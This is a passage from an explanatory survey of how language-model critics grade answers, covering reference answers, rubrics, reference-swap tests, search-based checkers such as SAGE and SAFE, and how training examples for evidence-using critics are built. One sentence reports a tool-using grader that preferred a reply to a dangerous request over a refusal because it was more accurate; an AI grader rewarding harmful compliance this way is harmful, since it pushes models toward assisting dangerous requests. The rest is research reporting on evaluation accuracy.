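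Comparing an answer with a reference can still be difficult. Yan and colleagues built a harder set from 1,000 answers on which five strong critics had split three to two. GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the ordinary set and 72.6% on this one. Many errors on the ordinary set were false rejections, such as rejecting a correct formula because the answering model had left it unsimplified. But 709 of the 1,000 hard answers were wrong, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. This is weak evidence, since the pool from which they drew the set may already have contained more wrong answers than correct ones.

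### Checking against documents

A reference answer exists only if somebody has already answered the question, but a document can help with new questions if it contains the relevant facts. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks answers about companies' finances against figures the companies have filed, and recomputes results where it can. In one test, 190 of 357 multi-step answers from five models were wrong. An ordinary language-model critic accepted 120 of the wrong answers, a false agreement rate of 63%. FinVerify accepted 21, or 11%.

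FinVerify also rejected 65 of the 167 right answers, while the ordinary critic rejected 12. It gave no verdict on 67 answers, some right and some wrong. It accepted only 69 right answers, so models graded this way would get no credit for more than half of their correct answers.

The trade-off does not always go in this direction. On two other sets of financial questions, FinVerify rejected far fewer right answers than the ordinary critic did (46 against 333 on FinQA, and 13 against 338 on TAT-QA), but it caught only 25 wrong answers on FinQA and 4 on TAT-QA. Its results depended heavily on whether the answers could be checked against the filings. It rejected 94 of 96 wrong answers in a test on filed numbers. In a set where many questions were about definitions or interpretations, it accepted 4 of 22 wrong answers because no filed figure contradicted them. The ordinary critic accepted the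 same four.

### Rubrics made of checkable facts

A long answer can be partly right, and a single verdict doesn't show which parts are wrong, so a rubric scores the parts separately. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) had experts write a reference answer for each of the 928 financial research tasks in BigFinanceBench, along with a rubric that awards points for separate steps of the derivation. An analyst can then see whether a wrong total came from the wrong source, the wrong accounting period or faulty arithmetic.

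In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) automated rubric writing. Their system retrieves passages for a question and has a language model write new queries based on each passage, for example by replacing a name with a related one. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. It discards passages from the wrong period. If the question is about the iPhone 17's camera, for example, it discards text written before that phone came out. From the remaining passages, the model extracts facts of about 10 to 20 words each, merges duplicates, and marks each fact as vital or merely useful.

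The critic, a small model called Search-Gen-V, reads the answer paragraph by paragraph. For each fact, it decides whether the paragraph supports it fully, partly or not at all, and the best label from any paragraph counts. The score is

*R* = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where the weight *wᵢ* is 1 for a vital fact and 0.5 for a useful one, and *vᵢ* is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support.

Suppose a rubric has three vital facts worth 1 point each and two useful facts worth 0.5 each, for a total of 4. An answer that fully states two vital facts, half-states the third and includes one useful fact earns 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, for a score of 0.75. The score stays at 0.75 if the answering model adds a false sentence on a point the rubric doesn't mention. It also stays the same if a later paragraph contradicts one of the facts, because only the best label for each fact counts. This kind of rubric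 measures how much of the required content an answer covers. It therefore reduces the risk of rewarding an answer that reads well and has little content, but an invented claim can pass unnoticed unless the critic also checks the claims the answer makes.

Search-Gen-V has 4 billion parameters. Training raised its average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.58 to 0.72, close to the 0.74 of a 235-billion-parameter model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied the labels counted as correct, so these scores measure agreement with that model, not with people.

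Ma and colleagues also tested Search-Gen-V on short questions, where the rubric is just the reference answer. Its F1 was 0.77, lower than the 0.82 of a program that accepts only exact matches. Combining the two, so that an answer was accepted if either accepted it, raised F1 to 0.94. The combination accepts everything Search-Gen-V accepts, so it cannot have fewer false agreements, and its gain over Search-Gen-V must come from fewer false rejections. Search-Gen-V had therefore been rejecting many right answers that matched the reference exactly.

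The rubrics also take one to two hours per question to build. More detailed grading instructions would be quicker to write, but they add no facts about the question. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long clinical answers, giving GPT-4o more detailed instructions did not consistently bring its ratings closer to the experts'.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), rubrics that draw on expert knowledge raised agreement among critics by 0.27 for academic writing and 0.22 for education, where professional standards exist, but lowered it by 0.06 for literature. Critics can agree more even when they are all wrong, so these figures don't show whether the rubrics made them more accurate.

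### Fine-tuning a critic on a domain

Knowledge can also go into the critic's weights. In *JudgePanel* (2026), a practitioner collects 200 to 500 human-labelled examples from a new field, and a panel procedure turns them into written deliberations. The critic then trains on these with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added weights so that the model keeps its general skills. A few hundred examples can probably teach a critic what specialists in a field look for, but they are too few to cover many of the field's facts.

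The *VerifyBench* results suggest that specialisation helps, though less than a reference does. Without references, two domain-specific reward models picked the right answer from a pair 75.9% and 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.4–69.6% for four general ones. With a reference, most of the larger language models scored above 90% at judging single answers from the same set, without a second answer to compare.

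Specialised critics are still uncommon in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted 43 studies with general-purpose critics and 6 with medically specialised ones. Eight of the 49 studies retrieved outside knowledge during evaluation. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for letting medical critics retrieve evidence, because even a specialised critic can confirm faulty reasoning when its parametric knowledge is wrong or out of date.

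### Whether critics follow the reference

References, documents and rubrics can help a critic only if it uses them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving critics false reference answers. For questions from four public datasets, they replaced each reference with either another answer of the same type from the same dataset (a random swap) or a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap). They kept only swaps that conflicted with the critics' own knowledge. For each question, they also wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped reference.

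This gives four pairings. For example, for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the random swap is Bing Russell, an American actor.

| Reference shown | Answer to grade | Correct verdict under the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Accept |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Accept |
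| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Reject |

The critic only has to compare two names, so the task needs no knowledge of the book. With the original references, all 13 critics were at least 92% accurate in the random-swap test. With the swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions. Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points on NQ-Open, a set of general questions people typed into Google, while the version trained to reason at length before answering lost 7.2. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Plausible swaps generally reduced accuracy less, though GPT-4o still lost 22.0 points on SciQ.

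A control experiment tested whether the critics were just bad at following the instructions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues took questions on which a critic's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the critic's answer the new reference. The drop nearly vanished, so critics can evidently do the comparison when the reference matches their own answer. The drops were also larger when the swapped-in name was famous, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is presumably less confident.

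However, the control does not separate the effect of the critic's beliefs from that of common sense. A critic's own answer is usually a sensible reply to the question, whereas Bing Russell is an absurd one, so a critic might reasonably suspect a mistake in the prompt. The smaller drops under plausible swaps suggest that absurdity explains part of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it, because believable references also caused errors.

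Changing the prompt helped only in part. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its SciQ drop under random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and worked examples made no difference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. But under plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop on all four sets.

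Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following the reference, and call the problem a fundamental limitation of current critics. Their data support the point about size for ordinary models. On NQ-Open, Qwen-3-4B lost 23.7 points of accuracy, and the larger Qwen-3-30B lost more. But among the reasoning versions, the larger model lost 13.8 points on SciQ, while the smaller lost 40.0. Given this and GPT-5's results, "fundamental" is too strong. Writing out reasoning can't fully explain the improvement, because it made GPT-4o worse under random swaps. The way these models were trained probably matters too. The problem may be minor for today's strongest models, but it still matters because developers often choose small critics to save computing time.

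### How overruling the reference leads to false agreement

Averaged over the critics, the most common error under random swaps was rejecting an answer that matched the reference, which the test counts as a false rejection. In the experiment, the critic was right about the world and the reference was wrong, but in ordinary use the reference is more often right and the critic wrong. A critic that trusts its own knowledge over the reference can then produce false agreement. If it shares a misconception with the answering model, it will overrule a reference that corrects the misconception and accept the wrong answer.

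The fourth pairing in the Mowgli table is an example of this, because the answer agrees with the critic's belief but contradicts the reference. The next table shows the two errors separately for SciQ, where most critics did worst.

| Critic | Random swap: rejects a matching answer | Random swap: accepts a contradicting answer | Plausible swap: rejects a matching answer | Plausible swap: accepts a contradicting answer |
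|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 85.3% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 57.9% | 5.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 7.3% | 76.0% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 5.6% | 25.4% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Under random swaps, GPT-4o mostly accepted an answer only if both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. The small reasoning model usually accepted an answer if either one did. It accepted 76% of the answers that contradicted the reference, so false agreements account for almost all of its 40.0-point drop in accuracy, which is similar to GPT-4o's. Plausible swaps are closer to real disagreements, and under these every critic in the table except GPT-4o wrongly accepted answers more often than it wrongly rejected them.

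The conflict doesn't cause all of these acceptances. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-30B each accepted about 16% of the believable wrong answers even when the original reference was provided and matched what they had learned in training. With the swapped reference, they accepted contradicting answers a little more than twice as often.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) contains a natural example of a critic ignoring its reference answer. Its researchers checked 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had given with a reference answer and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was meant to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The answering model replied that the two children have no names, and Gemini accepted this from its own knowledge. This was a mild case, because the reply fits another reading of the question.

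A critic is sometimes right to overrule a reference. Some of the critics in *No Free Labels* identified a deliberately falsified reference as wrong and still graded the answer correctly. A critic that always followed references like the ones GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench would have repeated their errors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues propose fine-tuning critics on cases where the correct verdict requires them to set aside their own beliefs. Such training would make a critic more likely to follow bad references as well as good ones, so it helps only where the references are more reliable than the critic.

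## Letting the critic search: the steps from claim to verdict

Someone has to choose reference answers, documents and rubrics before the critic starts, but a critic with a search tool finds its own material. It breaks a long answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, writes a query, searches, ranks and condenses the results, decides whether they settle the question, searches again if they don't, and gives a verdict. A mistake at any of these steps can lead the critic to accept a wrong answer, even when one more search would find a page that shows the answer is wrong.

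### Splitting a long answer into claims

The first systems checked long answers. FActScore (2023) split a text into atomic claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used Google Search instead. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language model to split the answer into individual facts, search for each one and judge from the results whether it holds. It then combines these judgements into a score for the whole answer.

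Splitting an answer into separate claims can drop the one that is wrong. In a test from *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), a sentence in one answer states that the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys, including the bell chamber, and that its columns and arches echo the cathedral next door. The tower has eight storeys. If the splitter keeps the claim about the arches and drops the one about the storeys, the critic finds nothing wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) reports this failure in its own, newer checking system, which sometimes overlooks a minor claim inside a longer sentence.

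Rewriting a claim can also change what it says. "The final design had nine storeys" doesn't name a building, so the system has to add the name before it can search. *TriQua* (2026) compared several splitters and found that VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, was the best at making claims self-contained. But VeriScore's claims also followed from the original text less often, apparently because it sometimes added information that wasn't there. If an answer is vague or wrong about a building's architect and the rewriter fills in the right name, the critic confirms a claim that the answer never made.

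*FIRE* (2024) reran SAFE with GPT-4o on three sets of claims, 559 in total. SAFE accepted 23% of the false claims in the first set and 40% in each of the other two, and it rejected 10% to 20% of the true claims. Requiring every claim in an answer to pass would stop most false agreement. But if the critic wrongly rejects 12% of true claims, as SAFE did on the first set, an answer with 20 true claims would pass only 0.88^20, or about 8%, of the time (assuming independent errors). Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that pass avoids this problem, but a single false claim among 20 then lowers the score by only five points out of 100.

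FIRE's own checker lets the model skip the search when it is confident. GPT-4o accepted 46% of the false claims in the first set in a version that never searched, and 29% when it could search. In the other two sets, search changed the figure by at most three percentage points. A critic with web access can evidently still miss the decisive page or fail to recognise it. Searching also costs money for every claim. Checking all 559 with SAFE and GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, took more than four hours and cost $3.36, mostly for search fees.

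### SAGE, a search loop for short answers

SAGE, the system that caught the error about the sitcom's theme song, checks short answers, so it needs no splitting. Badshah and colleagues presented it at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology. It has five components. A web search is one of them, and a single language model does the work of the other four:

- The query writer reads the question *x* and the record *M* of earlier rounds and produces a query, *qᵢ* = *Q*(*x*, *Mᵢ₋₁*).
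- The search engine returns up to three results, each with a title, a snippet of text and an address.
- The summariser condenses the results into a short evidence summary, *Eᵢ*.
- The reflection step compares the summary with the answer *ŷ* and notes whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and what is still missing: *rᵢ* = *Φ*(*x*, *ŷ*, *Eᵢ*).
- After a fixed number of rounds, normally three, the judge reads the question, the answer and the record, and accepts or rejects the answer with an explanation.

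The record is empty in the first round, so the first query depends on the question alone. In one example, the question was when a baseball pitcher last threw a perfect game, and the answer being judged was Félix Hernández's game of August 2012. SAGE searched for the last perfect game in Major League Baseball history and found Domingo Germán's, of June 2023. SAGE recorded in its reflection that the answer was out of date, and the judge rejected it. If the first query had been about Hernández's perfect game, it would probably have returned pages confirming that he threw one.

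### When the query repeats the answer's mistake

In the baseball case, SAGE's second query was about perfect games "after 2012", a year that came from the answer. The query writer never receives the answer itself, but from the second round on it receives the reflections, which discuss the answer. The year did no harm here because it directed the search towards later games.

In another case, including the proposed answer in a search query may have done harm. The question was when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened "before redevelopment". The right answer was 1978, but the answering model had said 2022, when the redeveloped hospital opened. The first search found 1978. The second query included "2022", so it returned pages about the move to the new building. The reflection after that search still noted that the question was about the earlier opening, but the judge accepted the wrong answer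 anyway, so the query does not fully explain the error.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured this effect on ten recent models. They built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. Some documents supported the right answer to a question, and some supported a wrong one. A model could make up to eight tool calls to search or open documents. In one condition, it received only the question. In the other, the user also offered a wrong guess and asked the model to check it, which in effect made the model a critic.

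The wrong guess lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42.0, mostly because their searches returned the contrary documents far less often. Luna tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words. The experiment cannot show whether Luna was looking for confirmation or merely copying the name.

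Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss with the same tools, so searching does not inherently cause the problem. Three other models lost 15 to 22 points, mainly because they got questions wrong even though they had usually opened a document with the right answer.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that slanted searches barely affected verdicts. In their fact-checking system, Llama 3.1 8B writes an imaginary article about a claim, and the system looks for real documents that resemble it. For 500 claims, they told the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or took a balanced view. About half the documents found under each instruction differed from those found under the others. But the supporting articles raised the share of claims judged "supported" by only four percentage points, and the refuting articles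 left it unchanged.

The effect was probably small partly because of the set-up. The documents came from fact-checking sites, where even a slanted search is likely to turn up a refutation. Llama also refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the claims. In Xiao and Yu's tiny collections, by contrast, a single wrong name in the query could keep the contrary documents out of the results. A critic that reads only the first few results of each search, as SAGE does, is probably closer to Xiao and Yu's case.

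Searching with only the question would keep the answer's mistake out of the query, but it would also give up the improved queries of later rounds. When Badshah and colleagues tried this, SAGE's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on accepted and rejected answers) fell from 0.96 to 0.84 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. It fell from 0.85 to 0.82 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page.

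Another remedy is to tell the model to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis. In Xiao and Yu's tests, when the user had supplied a wrong guess, this instruction raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30. It lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened contrary documents more often than before.

### Ranking and condensing the results

A search program ranks passages higher when they are similar to the query, so a query with a false premise favours passages that repeat the premise over passages that correct it.

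*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a ranker to counteract this. The system, CoRM-RAG, uses what the paper calls an evidence critic, though it scores passages, not answers. Training started with about 10,000 questions. A language model reworded each one five times, adding either a false belief or an irrelevant remark. For example, one rewording of the question about who painted the Mona Lisa assumes that Michelangelo did.

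Another language model then answered all five versions with a given passage in its context. The passage's score is the share of versions that the model answered correctly, so a passage that led to four correct answers scores 0.8. The evidence critic learned to predict these scores from the reworded question and the passage. Each training group contained one passage that had helped with at least one version and ten useless passages that a search with the reworded question had returned. In use, the critic reorders the top 100 search results.

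Liu and colleagues tested this on 3,610 reworded questions. Qwen3-8B answered 40.9% of them correctly with an ordinary ranker and 52.6% with the evidence critic. Accuracy on the original questions also rose, from 46.1% to 53.9%, so about two-thirds of the gain is unrelated to false premises. A simpler ranker, trained on the same reworded questions but scoring each passage separately, did as well as the evidence critic on the original questions (54.3%) but worse on the reworded ones (48.0%). Learning to compare passages within a group therefore seems to have mattered more for resisting misleading questions than exposure to them did.

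The evidence critic's training also has to include each kind of mistake. When Liu and colleagues left out questions that confuse one person or thing with another, as with Michelangelo, accuracy on such questions fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. Leaving out questions with a false belief about the topic, such as that Steve Jobs still runs Apple, lowered accuracy on those from 53.5% to 45.2%. A different model reworded the test questions, but in the same ways as in training, so the results may not carry over to other mistakes. The study measured how well a model answers misleading questions, not how well it critiques answers, though a critic whose query repeats a wrong answer is in a similar position.

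The study's most useful finding for critics is that the evidence critic's accuracy rose by 8.7 points when it could choose from the top 100 results instead of the top 10. Many corrective passages were therefore in the results, but too far down for a critic that reads only the first few.

Order matters even among the first few search results. Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer and one supporting the right answer on the same page of results and swapped their positions. When the wrong one came first, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt included all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the models. When searching, each model had only three tool calls, and some stopped before opening the second document. In trials where the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the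 wrong answer in the 58 where it opened a document supporting the right one, but adopted it in 43% of those where it didn't open one.

Condensing the search results can remove what the critic needs. A result typically shows a sentence or two, and the qualification that makes a claim false may be further down the page. According to *ElementCheck*, FaStFact, a successor to SAFE, retrieves longer sections of documents for this reason. The critic can also misread what it retrieves. *DeepFact* reports cases in which its system found closely matching evidence but missed the detail that mattered.

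### How much each step adds

Badshah and colleagues removed parts of SAGE to see what each contributed. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the majority view of three human raters, on 300 questions from each set. GPT-4o mini, called "GPT-4o" in the paper, both wrote and judged the answers. The three-judge vote added GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B as judges.

| Critic | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
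|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts from the same judge | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| No search, majority of three different judges | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, results go straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Adding one search improved a single judge more than adding two more judges did, which fits Gutiérrez's argument that new evidence can reduce a blind spot when more critics cannot. The summary and reflection add a smaller gain, which comes entirely from better use of the evidence because both use the same search results. According to Badshah and colleagues, the reflection helps by flagging off-topic results. Without it, the judge sometimes accepted a wrong answer because of irrelevant pages.

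Kappa does not separate the two kinds of error, but they can be worked out from other figures in the paper. It gives the share of answers that each judge accepted and how often the judge agreed with a GPT-4 grader that had the reference answers. On AmbigQA, the grader accepted 63% of GPT-4o mini's answers. The judge without search accepted 79% and disagreed with the grader on 30%. False agreements and false rejections therefore add up to 30% of all answers and differ by 16 points, which makes them 23% and 7%. Since 37% of the answers were wrong and 63% right, the false agreement rate was about 62% and the false rejection rate about 11%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

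| Critic | False agreement rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no search | 62% | 11% |
| AmbigQA, three rounds | 23% | 13% |
| HotpotQA, no search | 64% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, three rounds | 21% | 25% |

Search removed about two-thirds of the false agreements on both AmbigQA and HotpotQA. With search, the judge rejected almost no additional right answers on AmbigQA, but it rejected more than twice as many as before on HotpotQA. This is probably because a HotpotQA answer depends on several facts, and the judge may reject it if the search misses one. For example, SAGE rejected a right answer about the actor Donnie Yen's martial arts titles because no result mentioned them. The rates are approximate. The grader's kappa with the human raters was only 0.70 on AmbigQA, lower than SAGE's, so some of the remaining "errors" there are probably the grader's.

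More rounds do not always help. Performance dipped slightly at two rounds, when a refined query sometimes went off topic. It peaked at three and declined at four, because the extra results made the record longer and more repetitive. Badshah and colleagues chose three rounds based on such tests, so the 0.91 may be slightly too high. Past searches can also mislead a model about where to look next. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten unsuccessful searches, and most then changed strategy less often than after ten neutral searches. The drop was 4 to 17 percentage points for seven models and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next.

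The choice of search engine makes a large difference on ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, three rounds of search gave a kappa of 0.91 with Serper (which returns Google results), 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily. Three rounds with Tavily were only slightly better than one search with Serper (0.65). On HotpotQA, the three engines were within 0.04 of each other.

Checking one answer takes ten model calls and three searches. This costs about $0.0043 at April 2026 prices and takes 26 seconds, compared with under 2 seconds for a judge without search. The searches account for most of the cost but only about 3 of the 26 seconds. Answers can be checked in parallel, so the delay hardly matters when scoring a test set, though it would matter to someone waiting for a reply.

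SAGE's main judges, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are all old models. The 0.91 is the highest result on AmbigQA, and the lowest was 0.57, for GPT-3.5 judging its own answers. A stronger judge would probably start above 0.38 without search and gain less from it, except on questions about events after its training. It would probably also use the evidence better, since the more capable judges in the study generally did.

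### What went wrong in SAGE's remaining errors

Badshah and colleagues read 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The judge misread accurate evidence or reasoned badly from it | 32% |
| SAGE misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing | 23% |
| The evidence was incomplete | 15% |
| The evidence was inconclusive and the judge invented a justification | 13% |
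| The sources conflicted | 7% |

The shares add up to 90%, and neither the main text nor the appendix accounts for the other 10%. The analysis also does not separate false agreements from false rejections. Of the five examples in the appendix, only the hospital case is a false agreement.

Some of the examples also suggest that the categories are unreliable. In the example of faulty reasoning, SAGE rejected Guglielmo Marconi as the first person to communicate by wireless telegraphy because it found earlier demonstrations by others, which is at least arguable. In the example of an invented justification, SAGE rejected Sarah Michelle Gellar as the "Roseanne" star in *Scream 2* because it found that the star was Laurie Metcalf, which looks correct. The 32% is therefore a rough figure, but it indicates that better search alone would leave many errors in place.

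Off-topic queries seem to explain few of the errors. Badshah and colleagues' annotators agreed on 299 queries from these 100 cases, and only 21 of those were off topic.

The judge's instructions can also lead to false agreement. When the evidence is inconclusive, they allow the judge to rely on its own knowledge if it is confident, so it can accept an answer based on a misconception it shares with the answering model.

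### Search compared with a better prompt

A critic doesn't need a web search for every answer. The best way to check a program, for example, is to run it. Findeis and colleagues built a critic that first selects which of three tools suits each answer: a fact checker that follows most of SAFE's steps, a tool that runs code, or a version of the code tool for checking calculations. A language model then uses the tools' results to pick the better of two answers. If no tool applies, the system uses an ordinary critic without tools.

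The fact checker was tested on pairs of long answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to 100 prompts, with one to three wrong names, numbers or dates inserted into one answer in each pair. Preferring the altered answer is the closest equivalent to false agreement in a pairwise test. When prompted only to choose the better text, GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer in 63% of pairs without tools, and the full system raised this to 81%. With the more detailed ArenaHard prompt, which instructs the critic to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools, and the full system reached 80% with that critic as its fallback.

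A better prompt alone therefore added 15 points, nearly as much as the tools did. The prompt supplied no facts, so GPT-4o must already have had the knowledge to catch many of the errors but not used it when the prompt was simple. Similarly, in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, GPT-4 graded better after solving the problem itself. If researchers compare a searching critic only with one given a simple prompt, they will credit search with improvements that more careful checking could have produced.

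Search may help a critic with a good prompt by more than the two points in this comparison. The system used its fallback critic in just 2.2% of these pairs, so the 80% and 81% come from nearly the same system. In the other pairs, it never combined the ArenaHard prompt with the search results. The altered answers were also about subjects that GPT-4o's training data covers well, such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A critic trained before June 2023 could not verify Germán's perfect game without search, however good its prompt.

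Running code helped far more. For each of 310 difficult programming problems, Findeis and colleagues paired a correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4. Critics without tools chose the correct program in 26–42% of pairs, worse than guessing, perhaps because they favour text that resembles their own. Tools raised accuracy from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5 and from 38% to 72% for GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt. On these problems, the ArenaHard prompt alone did not make up for the lack of tools. On simple programming tasks, where critics without tools were right more than 97% of the time, the tools reduced accuracy by up to nine points.

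The mathematics results were mixed. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the system chose correctly only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools did better. On 483 problems from RewardMATH, the tools raised accuracy from 75% to 93% with the simple prompt and from 88% to 93% with ArenaHard. The selection of the first set may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4o had already failed on those problems and a calculator cannot help a critic that sets up the wrong calculation.

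Choosing a tool can introduce errors. Findeis and colleagues read 30 cases outside the tools' intended fields in which the system had used a tool and picked the wrong reply. In nine of them, the tool was unsuitable. For example, the system fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request, one of which was a refusal, and preferred the other because it was more accurate.

Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o direct access to web search and a code interpreter, without the steps for choosing a tool, splitting the answer and combining the findings. Its accuracy did not improve noticeably on any of four test sets, and with the ArenaHard prompt it often replied in a format that their program could not read. GPT-4o needed the fixed steps to benefit from the tools. Later critics instead learn how to search, using reinforcement learning.

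## Building training examples for critics that use evidence

SAGE used ordinary language models and left their weights unchanged. A developer can instead train a critic on solved cases, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Each case pairs a claim and some evidence with a critique and verdict, and training adjusts the critic's weights to make it more likely to write that critique and verdict. The critic learns whatever the cases contain, including their mistakes, so most of the work is building the cases.

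### What a training example contains

A training example has a claim or an answer (with its question, if there is one), some evidence, a verdict and usually a written critique. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, write these as a claim *c*, a document *d*, a critique *r* and a label *l*. Their critic, FenCE, learns by maximising

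Σ log P(*r*, *l* | *c*, *d*),

the log-probability of the given critique and label, summed over all examples. The critique explains which part of the document supports or contradicts the claim.

Each label depends on both the claim and the document paired with it. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a small critic for biomedical claims in *Med-V1*. In one example, a language model read an article and wrote the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants better than a rival drug. Another article on the same comparison found the least blood loss with the rival, so the claim is labeled "supported" when paired with the first article and "contradicted" when paired with the second.

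Human labels are the most trusted source of verdicts, but they are slow to produce. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes for each difficult case they rechecked in *Verifying the Verifiers*. At that speed, labelling the 1.5 million examples behind Med-V1 would take about 100,000 hours. A stronger language model can supply verdicts and critiques with far less work. Controlled corruption takes even less, because whoever inserts an error into a right answer already knows that the result is wrong.

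### Plausible errors and silent documents

If the wrong answers in a training set are clumsy, a critic can learn to recognise clumsiness and go on accepting wrong answers that read well. Inserting errors into correct answers carries this risk, since those errors may not resemble the ones that models make. For this reason, *CECOR* (2026), which trains a model to correct false claims, starts with synthetic errors and then adds a round of reinforcement learning on naturally occurring ones. In *RAG-Critic*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by collecting wrong answers that language models had actually given.

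The evidence should also vary. Some documents should support the claim, some should contradict it, and some should be on the right topic but not settle it. Without the last kind, the critic isn't trained on searches that fail to find an answer, and it may treat any page on the right topic as confirmation.

Each kind of evidence should also come from the same mix of sources. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) merges two collections of scientific claims into a test set of 2,035. All 152 "contradict" claims come from one collection and all 1,025 "not enough evidence" claims from the other. A critic trained on such a mixture could tell these two labels apart by recognising the collection, without comparing the claim and the document.

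Jin and colleagues used retrieval to make their examples varied. They sampled a million articles from PubMed, an index of medical research, and had GPT-4o mini write two claims for each, one that the article might support and one that it might refute. A search program then found the ten most relevant articles for each claim, and three language models voted on whether each article supported it. In the 1.5 million resulting examples, the article agrees with the claim 38% of the time, is neutral 36% of the time and contradicts it 25% of the time. Many of the contradictions are real disagreements in the literature, which are harder to spot than a swapped name.

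### One claim, three training items

FenCE's data includes the false claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman was born on November 29, 1977. He was born in 1976. The table shows three training items built from this claim. The first row follows FenCE's example, and the other two are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A biography that gives his birth date as November 29, 1976 | The day and month match, but the document gives 1976, not 1977. | Contradictory |
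| A passage about his directing studies and his start in theatre | The passage covers his education and early career and gives no date of birth. | Unverified |
| The biography from the first row, with the year changed to 1977 | The document gives exactly this date. | Supported |

The first item trains the critic to compare details, since everything except one digit matches. The second trains it to recognize that a page about the right person may not settle the claim. FenCE counts both "contradictory" and "unverified" as not factual, so when a search fails, it rejects the claim even if the claim is true.

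The third item is debatable because, like the fine-tuning that Lee, Hwang and colleagues propose, it would train the critic to follow its evidence over its own knowledge, even when the evidence is wrong. Such items make sense if the verdict means "this document supports the claim", but they do harm if people will read it as "the claim is true". FenCE's procedure would discard the item because it keeps a new document only if the verdict on it agrees with the original human label. Med-V1's procedure would keep the item because it gives every pair a new label.

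### Three systems from 2023

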